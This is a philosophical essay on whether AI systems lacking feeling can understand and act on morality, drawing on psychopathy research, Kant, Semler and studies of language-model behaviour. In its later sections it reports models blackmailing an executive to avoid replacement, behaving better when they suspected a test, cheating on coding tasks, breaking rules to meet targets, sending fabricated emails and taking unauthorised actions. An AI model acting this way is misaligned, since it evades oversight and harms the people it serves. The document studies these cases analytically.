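Zombies that behave like people but feel nothing are hypothetical, so philosophers have turned to real people who seem to lack some of the relevant feelings. Psychopaths usually reason normally and can state moral rules, but they show little guilt, remorse or sympathy. If they also failed to grasp what makes moral wrongs different from other wrongs, that would be some evidence that moral concepts depend on feeling.

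The usual test comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who began using it with children in the 1970s. It asks people to separate moral wrongs from merely conventional ones. These are typical answers:

| Question | One child hits another | A child wears pyjamas to school |
|--|--|--|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong at a school with no rule against it? | Yes | No |
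| Why is it wrong? | It hurts the other child | It breaks the school's rules |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children answer in roughly this way by age four. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the test to 10 psychopathic and 10 non-psychopathic offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopaths answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopaths responded to both kinds of wrong in the same way.

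Philosophers have drawn large conclusions from those ten men. Neil Levy concluded that psychopaths see hurting someone as no more wrong than double-parking, and that there are grounds for excusing them from moral responsibility altogether. But as *Psychopaths and blame* points out, Blair's psychopaths made the opposite mistake. They tended to deny that any of the acts would be acceptable, no matter who allowed it, so they treated the pyjamas like the hitting. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed. This may be true, but a prisoner who exaggerates how wrong everything is could easily be hiding a normal grasp of the difference between breaking a convention and hurting someone.

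Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, tried to remove this problem by using a forced-choice format, which made it harder to make a good impression by condemning everything. They tested 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, and an offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. Some parts of the psychopathy scale helped explain performance, as did IQ, so the study doesn't show that psychopaths' moral judgement is normal in every respect. The researchers concluded only that there wasn't enough data to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

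That conclusion is modest, but a sample of 109 deserves more weight than one of 20, and a wider review is consistent with it. In 2013 Jana Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed studies that used Turiel's test and five other tools, and tentatively concluded that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgements are much subtler than their behaviour would suggest.

People with psychopathic traits seem to differ more clearly from others in what they support and what they would choose. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, gave 222 male offenders a questionnaire about five areas of morality and found that those with higher psychopathy scores gave weaker support to preventing harm and to fairness. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* presented 102 students with ten moral dilemmas and asked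 both whether an action was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, more often said they would take the utilitarian option, but they did not judge it acceptable more often. The students were imagining what they would do, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that weak feeling affects choice more than judgement.

### Whether the test measures feeling

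The philosopher Shaun Nichols has argued that feeling separates the two columns of the table. He thinks people treat a rule as more than a convention when the thought of breaking it produces a strong emotion. He tested this with a rule that has no obvious connection to harm, asking people about a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water and then drinks it. The results were roughly what Hume would have predicted. People tended to say that this would be wrong even if the hosts had allowed it, and those who were less easily disgusted were more willing to let the hosts decide.

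Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron then repeated the experiment and asked whether Bill's behaviour had affected anyone badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 71% of their participants thought it had, because of the other guests. When the researchers measured how easily people were disgusted two weeks before asking about Bill, disgust was no longer linked to their answers. Whether people thought someone had come to harm did predict their answers. A being could presumably judge whether someone had come to harm without feeling disgust.

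Language models can also sort moral wrongs from conventional ones. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler 2025) attributes this to the statistical patterns they learn, and doesn't treat the ability as enough to make them moral agents. If models feel nothing, passing the test can't require feeling. But the facsimile problem applies here too, since the test's standard examples must be very common in the models' training text.

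### What the comparison can support

If psychopaths do know right from wrong, they are counterexamples to the claim that having moral concepts requires much concern for others. They don't refute the claim that a moral agent must have felt some harm, because psychopaths feel pain. Véliz relies on this difference, arguing only that sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, is necessary for moral agency, while allowing that moral emotions may be necessary as well. She also cites evidence that people with psychopathic traits who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, but we can't learn much about a being that feels nothing from a correlation among people who all feel something.

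Knowing that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it is also fairly basic moral knowledge. Someone could have it without being able to explain why hitting is wrong or to judge an unfamiliar case. Dishaw's hedge fund manager would pass the test easily. So even if psychopaths got a perfect score, that wouldn't settle whether they have moral understanding.

The comparison with psychopaths is a poor guide to how a machine would behave. Psychopaths do harm partly because they want things, such as money or excitement, and little holds them back. A machine without feelings would have no sympathy for the mother, but it also wouldn't get bored or want to inherit her house. How it treated her would depend on the goals and habits it had learned in training, which could be much better or much worse than a psychopath's.

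### Reason without ready sympathy

Immanuel Kant thought that reason could play the role in morality that Hume gave to feeling. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a kind man whose grief has left him without sympathy for others. The man still helps people in need because he sees it as his duty, and Kant says his conduct now has genuine moral worth for the first time. If this is right, someone can recognise a moral reason and act on it without being moved by pity.

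Kant only partly supports the idea that a machine could understand morality without feeling. He believed that recognising a duty produces a particular feeling, respect for the moral law, and that a person with no moral feeling would be morally dead. But he also thought that a purely rational being with no desires to overcome wouldn't need this feeling. A Kantian could therefore say that humans need feeling to be moved by morality, and leave open whether every moral agent does. Whether a machine could be rational in Kant's sense is a separate question.

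The philosopher Jeanette Kennett defended a broadly Kantian view in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling, so they can't easily rely on empathy to show them what to do. Yet many are very conscientious. They may patiently work out what they owe to someone whose reactions puzzle them, and care a great deal about getting it right. If empathy were the basis of morality, we might expect them to be as indifferent to morality as psychopaths are. Kennett concludes that what matters is a concern to act for good reasons.

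Elisa Aaltola reads the same comparison differently. She distinguishes cognitive empathy, or representing what another person feels, from affective empathy, or sharing the feeling to some extent. On her account, psychopaths are good at cognitive empathy and poor at affective empathy, while the reverse is true of autistic people. A psychopath may see exactly how frightened the mother is and exploit it, while an autistic daughter may miss the fear at first but be very upset when she learns of it. If Aaltola is right, the comparison supports Hume after all. Many autistic people would also reject the idea that they lack empathy, and say that other people misread them just as often.

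Even if Kennett is right, she has shown only that moral concern can exist without quick, intuitive empathy. Autistic people feel pain, affection and indignation, so their example leaves open whether a being that felt nothing could have any moral concern.

### Semler's case for moral agency without consciousness

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) examines that possibility. Semler imagines a robot that has every other capacity a moral agent needs but lacks phenomenal consciousness, so there is nothing it is like to be the robot. She then argues that none of these four capacities requires consciousness: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and moral understanding.

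Semler's account of moral understanding uses Hills's six abilities, a list that includes explaining and inferring but not feeling. For moral concepts, she takes pain as the hardest case. The concept of pain includes more than how pain feels. We think of somebody else's pain from outside, as something that the person wants to stop and that gives others a reason to help. The robot could know all this and lack only the knowledge of how pain feels. Its grasp of the concept would be incomplete, but Semler points out that nobody grasps any concept completely.

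She also argues that our own experience helps us less than we think. Having been sad doesn't let someone understand depression, and a depressed friend might fairly object to being told that it does. We can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we have no idea what its suffering is like.

Raffaele Rodogno argued that a being without moral emotions cannot fully grasp what "morally wrong" means. He compared such a being to a blind woman with a device that tells her the colour of everything she touches. She could draw most of the inferences about colour that sighted people draw, but he thinks she would miss some, such as why a colour seems calming. Semler replies that she could learn that blue calms people, and even why, and that it would be far too strict to say she has no concept of red.

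As Semler admits, the people in her examples are all conscious. They lack a particular experience, whereas Véliz's objection is about having none. Semler reasonably answers that her opponents have to explain why a little first-hand pain would make the difference to understanding something as broad as morality. Someone who has never been afraid could still know that the mother's fear will keep her awake, that patients in her position often want someone with them, and that some people give up months of life to avoid certain treatments. We can tell from choices like these how bad people find an experience, not just that they dislike it. If also knowing what the fear is like would never change the advice, it is hard to see why someone would need that knowledge to understand why deceiving her would be wrong.

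A defender of Véliz could reply that the knowledge machines lack would change their advice. A person who remembers being frightened in a hospital may notice something that no patient has ever written down, much as Sliwa thinks first-hand experience reveals things that testimony leaves out. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument a prediction about what machines will miss, which we can test by comparing their advice with advice from people who have been ill.

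Caring is harder to replace than information. Véliz thinks that a being must feel the pull of a reason in order to act on it. Semler replies that many desires involve no particular feeling. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard needn't long for it. A robot could similarly want other people to do well, and it might have fewer selfish desires than we do because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. Critics may find it odd to call this caring, and the disagreement is partly about that word. But it is also about whether a moral judgement can motivate anyone without an accompanying feeling.

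Semler's Oxford thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, completed in January 2025 and supervised by Véliz and Hills, concludes that AI systems could be moral agents in principle but that existing ones are not. She argues that they lack the beliefs, desires and intentions needed for intentional action, and have only minimal moral competence. She doesn't count their lack of consciousness as a reason. Developers have since replaced the systems she examined, so her verdict on AI systems' competence may need revising, but her argument about consciousness doesn't depend on which models she looked at.

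### Emotions defined by what they do

So far "feeling" has meant felt emotion, but emotions also have causes and effects. A nurse's fear for a patient usually has a cause, such as a falling pulse. The fear draws her attention to the monitor, makes other tasks seem less urgent and prompts her to call a doctor. A functionalist would say that any state with enough of these causes and effects is fear. A critic would say that a machine might have a state with the same causes and effects but feel nothing.

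There is good reason to expect language models to have some states of this kind, because representing whether a writer is furious or ashamed helps a model predict the next sentence of a letter. But representing a writer's shame is very different from being ashamed, so researchers have to check what such a state does.

Two pieces of interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside models, show the difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Ala Tak and colleagues, 2025) examines how models identify the emotion of a person described in a text. Psychologists think that people's emotions depend on how they appraise a situation, for example on who they believe is responsible for it. The researchers found representations of such appraisals inside the models, and altering these representations shifted the emotion that the models attributed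 to the person in the expected direction. This is causal evidence about how models recognise emotions, but it doesn't show that these representations affect how a model treats anyone.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers studied behavior in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then used the model's activations to find a direction for each emotion, much as Yu and colleagues did for moral foundations. The directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the direction for fear became more active as the researchers raised the stated dose to a dangerous level.

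The researchers then strengthened or weakened some of these directions to see how the model's behavior changed. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs. Blackmail became more common when the researchers strengthened the direction for desperation, and less common when they strengthened the one for calm. Strengthening the desperation direction also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly.

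So changing an emotion-like state can change conduct, including conduct that matters morally. Anthropic studied its own model in invented situations, and other laboratories would need to repeat the study on theirs. But the finding makes it hard to maintain that emotion in a language model is only a matter of vocabulary. Olah may have had this kind of finding in mind when he spoke at the Vatican of states that work like joy and fear.

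Whether these states amount to moral concern is much less clear. Strengthening positive emotions such as love and happiness made the model more sycophantic, meaning more willing to tell users what they want to hear. A more loving assistant might therefore be more likely to write the false translation for the son, since he is the user. Concern for the mother would have to be about her, arise from facts such as her inability to read the letter, and persist when her son is displeased. Researchers could look for such a state, weaken it and see whether the assistant begins to overlook her.

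The emotion directions also differ from human moods. The Anthropic researchers found that these directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to produce. The same directions are active when the model writes about a frightened character and when it responds to a frightening request. A person's worry about her mother can last all week, but nothing in these results suggests that a model stays worried after the conversation has turned to something else.

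### What the experiments leave open about experience

The Anthropic researchers say that their results don't show whether models feel anything, and no experiment of this type could. A philosophical zombie feels nothing but, by definition, has states that do everything fear does. Strengthening those states would change its behaviour exactly as strengthening our fear would change ours.

Asking the model doesn't help much either, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. Freire and colleagues note that people attribute minds along two dimensions, agency (such as planning and self-control) and experience (such as pain and pleasure), and that evidence for the first isn't automatically evidence for the second. Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms feel, and suspects that feeling may need a living body, with a heart that speeds up and skin that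 sweats. She may be right, but nobody has yet confirmed this hypothesis about consciousness. The third step of the argument, that machines feel neither harm nor concern, is therefore a reasonable assumption, not an established fact.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the mother needs. If she needs someone to see why the false translation would wrong her, Semler's argument gives some reason to think a being without feelings could do it. But on the night after she hears the diagnosis, she may want to talk to someone who has been afraid too. Semler's thesis allows that a moral agent without consciousness could not fill some roles in people's lives, and this may well be one of them.

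## Acting on moral judgement

An assistant could notice everything that matters in the son's request, conclude that it shouldn't falsify the letter, and then falsify it. It could also decline for a reason that has nothing to do with his mother. In both cases, its moral judgement would have failed to guide its conduct, though only the false letter would look bad to an observer.

### The honest shopkeeper

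In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. But honesty is also good for business, and if the shopkeeper is honest only to keep his customers, he acts in agreement with duty but not from duty. His honesty then has no moral worth, which is the credit people earn for doing the right thing for the right reason. On an ordinary day, nobody could tell him from a shopkeeper who is honest on principle. The difference shows when he could cheat without losing business, for example when serving a confused tourist who will never come back.

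Philosophers disagree about what the right reason is. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although everyone around him has taught him that this is stealing. Huck thinks he is doing wrong, but Arpaly gives him credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even if he doesn't recognise it as a moral reason. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), Markovits defends the similar view that an action has moral worth when the reasons that motivate it are the reasons that make it right. The shopkeeper would then need to care that the tourist would lose money unfairly, but he wouldn't need to think about duty.

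Sliwa disagrees in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*. She thinks a morally worthy action comes from a concern to do what is right and knowledge that the action is right. Huck doesn't know that his action is right, so on her account it lacks moral worth. An example from Barbara Herman shows why someone might want this stricter condition. Late at night, a kind man sees a stranger struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum, and his sympathy moves him to help. It would move him just as much if the stranger were a thief. Markovits could answer that nothing makes it right to help a thief, so the man's sympathy earns him credit only when he helps someone who ought to be helped.

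Markovits's view is easier for a machine to satisfy in one respect. An assistant that declined because the mother can't check the translation would be acting for the reason that makes declining right, even if it had no concept of duty. On Sliwa's view, it would also need to have moral knowledge and care about using it.

The two kinds of motive can lead to different actions when someone argues badly but persuasively. If the son makes a clever case that deceiving his mother is right, an assistant that wants to do whatever is right might believe him and write the letter, while one that cares about her might still decline even after losing the argument. In the experiment by Chiu and colleagues, an expert's essay easily changed models' choices, which looks more like following the latest argument than like a settled concern for anyone in the story.

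### Whether a moral judgement must motivate

Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. Externalists think the motivation comes from something else, such as a separate desire to be good. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* takes the internalist view, describing moral judgements as "where thought becomes practical."

The philosopher Michael Smith supports internalism with an example about voting. You plan to vote for one party because you think you ought to, but a friend persuades you that you ought to vote for its rival. If you are a good person, you will now be motivated to vote for the rival. Smith thinks an externalist can explain this only by saying that good people want, above all, to do whatever is right. He calls that desire a fetish, because good people care directly about honesty and their families and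 friends. Sliwa's account of moral worth gives a concern for doing right a much more respectable role, so not everyone will accept Smith's argument.

Externalists appeal to the amoralist, who knows that lying is wrong but doesn't care. Psychopaths may be real examples, though the evidence about what they know is mixed. Internalists often reply, following R. M. Hare, that the amoralist uses the word "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Depression is a harder case for them. A woman who visits her sick uncle every week may become so depressed that she feels no inclination to go, yet still believe she should and reproach herself for staying at home. Many internalists therefore say only that moral judgements motivate people who are practically rational, and depression interferes with practical rationality.

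Hare's reply applies rather well to language models. A model that writes "this would be wrong" may be reporting what people call wrong, which is roughly what it learned to predict. If such sentences never affected what it did, an internalist would have good grounds to deny that it was making moral judgements. On this view, no machine could make sincere moral judgements without being motivated by at least some of them. An externalist could accept that the machine understood morality perfectly but had no motivation to act on it.

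However, neither side treats a single lapse as decisive. Even strict internalists allow that a stronger motive can defeat a moral one, as in Dishaw's example of the weak-willed hedge fund manager. So it matters a lot whether an assistant never acts on its moral verdicts or sometimes does. If it declines most requests to deceive patients but gives in when the user begs, its verdicts still influence what it does, and an internalist can count them as judgements.

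The motivation also need not be a feeling. Semler points out that the view that it must be one fits best with psychological egoism, the theory that people only ever act for their own pleasure, which most philosophers reject. If people sometimes help others just because it is right, something other than the prospect of feeling good can motivate an agent.

### Purves, Jenkins and Strawser on machines and reasons

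In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that machines can't act for moral reasons. They write about autonomous weapons, which would decide whom to kill without a person's approval, but much of their argument would also apply to the son's assistant.

The first argument is that no machine can exercise moral judgement, because a machine has to follow rules its programmers give it and no list of rules can capture moral judgement. The claim about lists comes from philosophers such as John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy. Sanwoolu (2025) illustrates it with an example of Dancy's. Causing someone pain is wrong. It may not be wrong if the pain is a lawful punishment for an offence, but it is wrong after all if the court convicted an innocent person. Each new fact reverses the moral judgement, and nobody can say in advance which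 fact will be the last to do so.

*Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post about the paper, objects that a machine can learn from sample cases without programmers writing down any moral principles. Language models have made this objection much stronger, since no programmer writes rules for requests like the son's. Rules for multiplying numbers aren't moral rules, just as the chemistry of a neuron isn't a code of ethics, so a defender can't answer the objection by saying that a trained network still follows an algorithm because each step is arithmetic.

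Their other argument concerns motives, and better programming doesn't obviously answer it:

1. Anyone who makes life-or-death decisions in war should act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason involves an attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the action, or finding that it stands out when you think about what to do.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So there is always a moral objection to letting machines make these decisions.

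To support the first step, Purves and colleagues imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the deaths he causes, and a racist soldier who attacks only legitimate targets but does so out of hatred. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to war, even if they did nothing illegal. Purves and colleagues accept that the objection can be outweighed, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

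*Should we stop killer robots* uses invented numbers to show how a machine without moral judgement could attack fewer wrong targets than a soldier who has it. In the example, the soldier picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and the machine does so 5% of the time. Over 100 decisions, the machine would attack 15 fewer wrong targets. It would be hard to convince the people spared that the soldier should have been used instead because he had better motives.

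Real soldiers also act from fear, anger and boredom. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On this view, comparing motives alone favours human soldiers only if we assume they always act for the right reasons.

The soldier examples may also show less than they seem to. The sociopath disturbs us partly because he might stop obeying the law when it no longer suited him. Purves and colleagues can stipulate that he never will, but we may still react as if he might. If so, the examples show that motives matter because they help predict future conduct, which is also why a tourist should care what kind of shopkeeper he is dealing with. An assistant that declines to deceive patients only because similar answers scored well in training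 might deceive them in a situation its training didn't cover.

The third step bears most on the claim about machines, and it is weaker than it was in 2015. If an attitude towards a reason is a state with a certain role, as functionalists think, then researchers can look for it inside a model. They have already changed some of a model's behaviour by altering its internal states, though nobody has yet traced a particular moral reason through to an action. People who reject functionalism will say that even a complete trace would leave out the attitude itself. In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Michael Skerker, Purves and Jenkins put more weight on understanding, holding that artificial agents can't understand the value of a human life.

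### Sanwoolu's functional equivalent

Sanwoolu accepts that machines lack the freedom and respect for the moral law that Kant required of moral agents, but she denies that this stops them from following his principles. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. Under Kant's formula of universal law, we should act only on maxims that we could will everyone to follow. Sanwoolu thinks a machine could form maxims and test them against this formula, even though it wouldn't do so out of duty.

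Dancy's example raises the problem of how the machine would know which facts to include in the maxim. Sanwoolu answers that people use practical judgement, moving back and forth between rules and cases. Suppose you promised Toby $5,000. You start from the maxim that you should keep your promises, then notice that he threatened you, and revise it to say that promises made under duress aren't binding. You can will everyone to follow the revised maxim, so you may keep the money.

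Sanwoolu argues that language models have a functional equivalent of practical judgement in self-attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs every word in a text against the others. Self-attention lets a model treat "lies" differently in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down". She sees a parallel because, in both self-attention and practical judgement, context determines which general category a particular thing belongs to.

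Sanwoolu told Google's Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it to state his maxim as a Kantian would. Gemini suggested that he was willing to waste energy, and concluded that his maxim failed Kant's test. When she asked for other possibilities, it suggested that Harry couldn't afford a better oven, or that he would use this one once while working towards something more sustainable. She regards this as simulated sensitivity to context. She also notes that Gemini's objections were mostly about bad consequences, whereas Kant's test is whether a person could consistently will the maxim for everyone.

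Her answer to Dancy's problem is promising, but self-attention itself is not the equivalent of moral judgement, since a spam filter or a model trained to deceive can use the same mechanism. A particular model may have learned to do something with self-attention that is equivalent to judgement, but we can find that out only by testing that model.

The oven example doesn't test this very well. Sanwoolu supplied the word "inefficient" and had to ask before Gemini mentioned money. Also, a maxim has to describe the action as the agent sees it. If Harry doesn't know that his oven wastes energy, wasting energy isn't part of his maxim, and none of the Gemini answers she prints mention that possibility.

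More importantly, Gemini was judging Harry's action and did not have to act itself. We could ask the son's assistant what maxim it would be acting on if it wrote the false translation. A plausible one is "I will mistranslate a medical letter whenever a relative asks me to." If every translator did this, patients would stop believing translations that came through their families, and the false letter would no longer deceive anyone. The maxim therefore fails Kant's test in roughly the way a false promise does. An assistant could explain this very clearly and still write the letter, in which case its skill with maxims would make no difference to the mother.

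Sanwoolu's argument mostly answers the worry that moral judgement can't be programmed. She agrees with the sceptics about motives. In the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, she says that machines don't become moral agents just because they "can act like one" and "can imitate one".

### What models say and what they choose

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested whether models act on the values they state. Models rated how strongly they agreed with each of 56 values in the context of a particular country and topic, then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The test covered 12 countries and 11 topics, for a total of 14,784 actions. The choices often didn't match the stated values, and the size of the gap varied considerably between models and situations.

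Picking one of two written actions is still close to answering a questionnaire. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers with what they wrote when a simulated user asked for help. The models tended to favour protective values such as avoiding harm in the multiple-choice questions, but shifted towards values such as the user's autonomy when responding to a user. This is worrying for the mother, because an assistant might select "do not falsify the letter" on a test and then give her son what he wants.

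The gap between moral judgement and action is larger in agents with tools. In December 2025, Li, Fung and colleagues published a benchmark of 40 scenarios in which the easiest way for an agent to meet its performance target was to break an ethical, legal or safety rule. The 12 models tested broke a rule in 1.3% to 71.4% of runs, with nine of them between 30% and 50%. When asked to assess the conduct separately, the models often judged their own actions as agents to be unethical.

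A separate assessment can't establish that this is weakness of will, although it sounds like it. Suppose an assistant condemns the false translation in 90 of 100 conversations and writes it in 40 of another 100. If these were the same 100 conversations, it would have acted against its own verdict in at least 90 + 40 − 100 = 30 of them. But they are different conversations, so in the 40 where it wrote the false translation, it may never have considered whether doing so was wrong. Some of the models that Kilov and colleagues tested were poor at picking out what matters. Such a model could easily condemn a violation that someone shows it but miss the same violation while working towards a target.

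A more useful figure is the share of runs in which a model judges an action to be wrong and then takes it anyway. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, provides some evidence of this kind. It tested 16 models in invented companies, including in an earlier version of the scenario in which an email assistant can avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before going ahead. Judging by what they wrote, they resemble the hedge fund manager who noticed the problem, though stated reasoning can misrepresent what caused an action.

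The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. A shopkeeper who gave correct change mainly when he suspected a customer was an inspector would show the same pattern. The scenario left the models few other options, and developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current systems behave.

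### Whether ethicists behave better

Before concluding that these models don't understand ethics, we should check whether people who understand it act accordingly. In a 2014 paper, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in unrelated fields. They asked several hundred American academics about topics including voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with their mothers, and checked some of the answers against behaviour they could observe. For instance, they sent the professors emails that looked like questions from students and counted the replies.

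Ethicists did not behave noticeably better overall. The clearest gap was over meat:

| | Rated regularly eating mammals as bad | Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal |
|--|--|--|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree in what they had eaten. A later replication in German-speaking countries found that ethicists did eat less meat, but found little sign that they behaved better in other areas. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as their peers, and that ethicists use their skill to work out what is right without aiming any higher.

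Hardly anyone thinks that ethics professors who eat meat despite judging it wrong fail to understand the arguments about animals. A model's failure to act on its moral judgement therefore doesn't automatically show that it lacks understanding either. But the comparison excuses only some lapses. An ethicist who eats a hamburger is giving in to an appetite that most of her colleagues share, and she would probably still refuse to falsify a safety record. An AI agent has no appetite for beef or money that we know of. Its moral judgement usually competes with a goal somebody gave it or with the user's wishes, and if the agent very often follows those instead, its judgement can't have had much force.

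### Rules and cultivated judgement

Developers can try to close the gap with rules, or by training a model to have good values and apply them itself. Anthropic explained why it favours the second approach in the constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and also uses in training. The constitution acknowledges that rules are predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and a model that follows one rigidly where it serves no purpose may learn the wrong lesson about itself. If Claude had to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't help the person, it might come to treat protecting itself as more important than meeting people's needs.

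Anthropic therefore keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping anyone build biological weapons, and otherwise relies mostly on judgement. It says it cares less about Claude's skill in moral theory than about Claude's ethical practice, since many people handle real situations wisely without any theory. Sliwa's Julie, who does the right thing but can't explain why, would meet this standard.

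The constitution asks Claude not to tell even white lies, but this applies to what Claude sincerely asserts. The son asked for a false translation, so writing it wouldn't deceive him. Whether to help him deceive someone else is a question about harm, and the constitution tells Claude to give weight to people outside the conversation, such as his mother. It doesn't specify how much weight she should get compared with the son's knowledge of his own family, so Claude has to judge that.

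The constitution also asks Claude not to act on some of its moral judgements. For now, it ranks not undermining human oversight above Claude's broader ethics, because training might have given Claude mistaken values that neither it nor Anthropic has noticed. Claude may openly refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it shouldn't use deception or sabotage. If it concluded that the son was wronging his mother, it could decline to help him, but it shouldn't secretly write to her. An observer who saw it do nothing further might wrongly infer that it didn't mean what it said.

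A description of how a model should behave is weak evidence of how it will behave. When Liu and colleagues put a detailed ranking of values in models' instructions, the models' behaviour matched the ranking only 14% better. Training on a document should have a deeper effect than an instruction, but developers still have to check what a model does in use. In the system card, a report released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic found low rates of misaligned behaviour overall but said the model was sometimes too eager when operating a computer. When asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote one and sent it. The son's assistant could do something similar by telling the clinic's doctors that his mother had agreed to let him receive her letters when nobody had asked her.

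### Unauthorised actions and understanding

During tests in 2026, AI agents also took serious actions that nobody had authorised. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated one such incident and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

Agents like these may have some idea of what is wrong with what they do, since their conduct fits several explanations. An agent might not register that it has crossed a boundary. It might register the boundary but treat it only as an obstacle, as Dishaw's hedge fund manager treats the wrongness of his plan. Or it might judge that it ought to stop but carry on because its training to complete tasks is stronger. Only the first of these agents clearly fails to recognise what matters, and even that agent might explain the boundary well if asked.

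Investigators can separate these possibilities to some extent by changing the situation in a safe simulation. If a reminder about the boundary stops the agent from crossing it, the agent had probably lost track of the boundary. If the reminder has no effect but a less demanding goal makes the agent stop, the agent was giving the boundary some weight, but less than the goal. An agent that crosses the boundary whenever doing so helps, however small the benefit, shows no sign of treating the boundary as a reason.

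An agent's attempt to hide an action suggests that it predicts people would object, which is a kind of social knowledge. But the agent may not understand why they would object. A boy who hides the pieces of a broken vase may know only that his mother will be angry, and not that the vase was the last thing she had from her own mother.

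## Answering for what one does

When the boy's mother finds the pieces, he has to answer for the vase. She may ask why he hid them, and he may apologise and go on feeling guilty long after she has forgiven him. Some philosophers think no machine could be in his position, however well it behaved, and that this alone stops it from being a moral agent.

### Strawson on resentment and guilt

The best-known account of answering to other people comes from *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962), a lecture about free will. Strawson thought philosophers had neglected how people react to each other's attitudes. If someone treads on your hand out of contempt, it may hurt no more than if he did it by accident while trying to help you, but you will resent it far more.

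P. F. Strawson calls feelings like resentment "reactive attitudes". Resentment and gratitude are responses to how someone treats us, indignation to how someone treats another person, and guilt to how we have treated others. All of them rest on a demand that people show each other some goodwill. If a son deceives his mother, she may resent it, her sister may be indignant on her behalf, and he may feel guilty.

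Strawson describes two ways resentment can be misplaced. Sometimes the act didn't show ill will, because the person was pushed or didn't know what would happen. We excuse him for that act, but still treat him as responsible in general. In other cases the person is a small child or severely deluded, and we stop making the usual demand for goodwill. We then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train him. We can talk to someone we see only in this way, but we can't really reason or quarrel with him.

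Most people probably take the objective attitude towards an AI assistant. If it mistranslates a letter, they want the developer to fix it, and they direct any resentment at the company.

Being answerable involves more than acting well. Suppose an AI assistant translates a mother's letters honestly for ten years. She can rely on it and be glad she has it. But its good record doesn't settle whether she could owe it gratitude, or have a complaint against it if it deceived her.

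*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) mentions a recent argument, based on Strawson's attitudes and Hannah Arendt's account of responsibility, that language models can be neither accountable nor authors. Strawson's own account is less decisive. He says we take the objective attitude to people who are incapable of ordinary relationships, but he doesn't say what a being must be made of to have them. Getting angry with something also doesn't make it answerable. Resenting the assistant would make sense only if its conduct could show regard or contempt for the mother, and there is still little evidence on whether it responds to her interests at all.

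### Sparrow on remorse and moral authority

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks no amount of such evidence would be enough. The argument of *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021), which draws on the work of Raimond Gaita, runs roughly as follows:

1. An ethical decision belongs to a particular person, who can't hand over responsibility for it.
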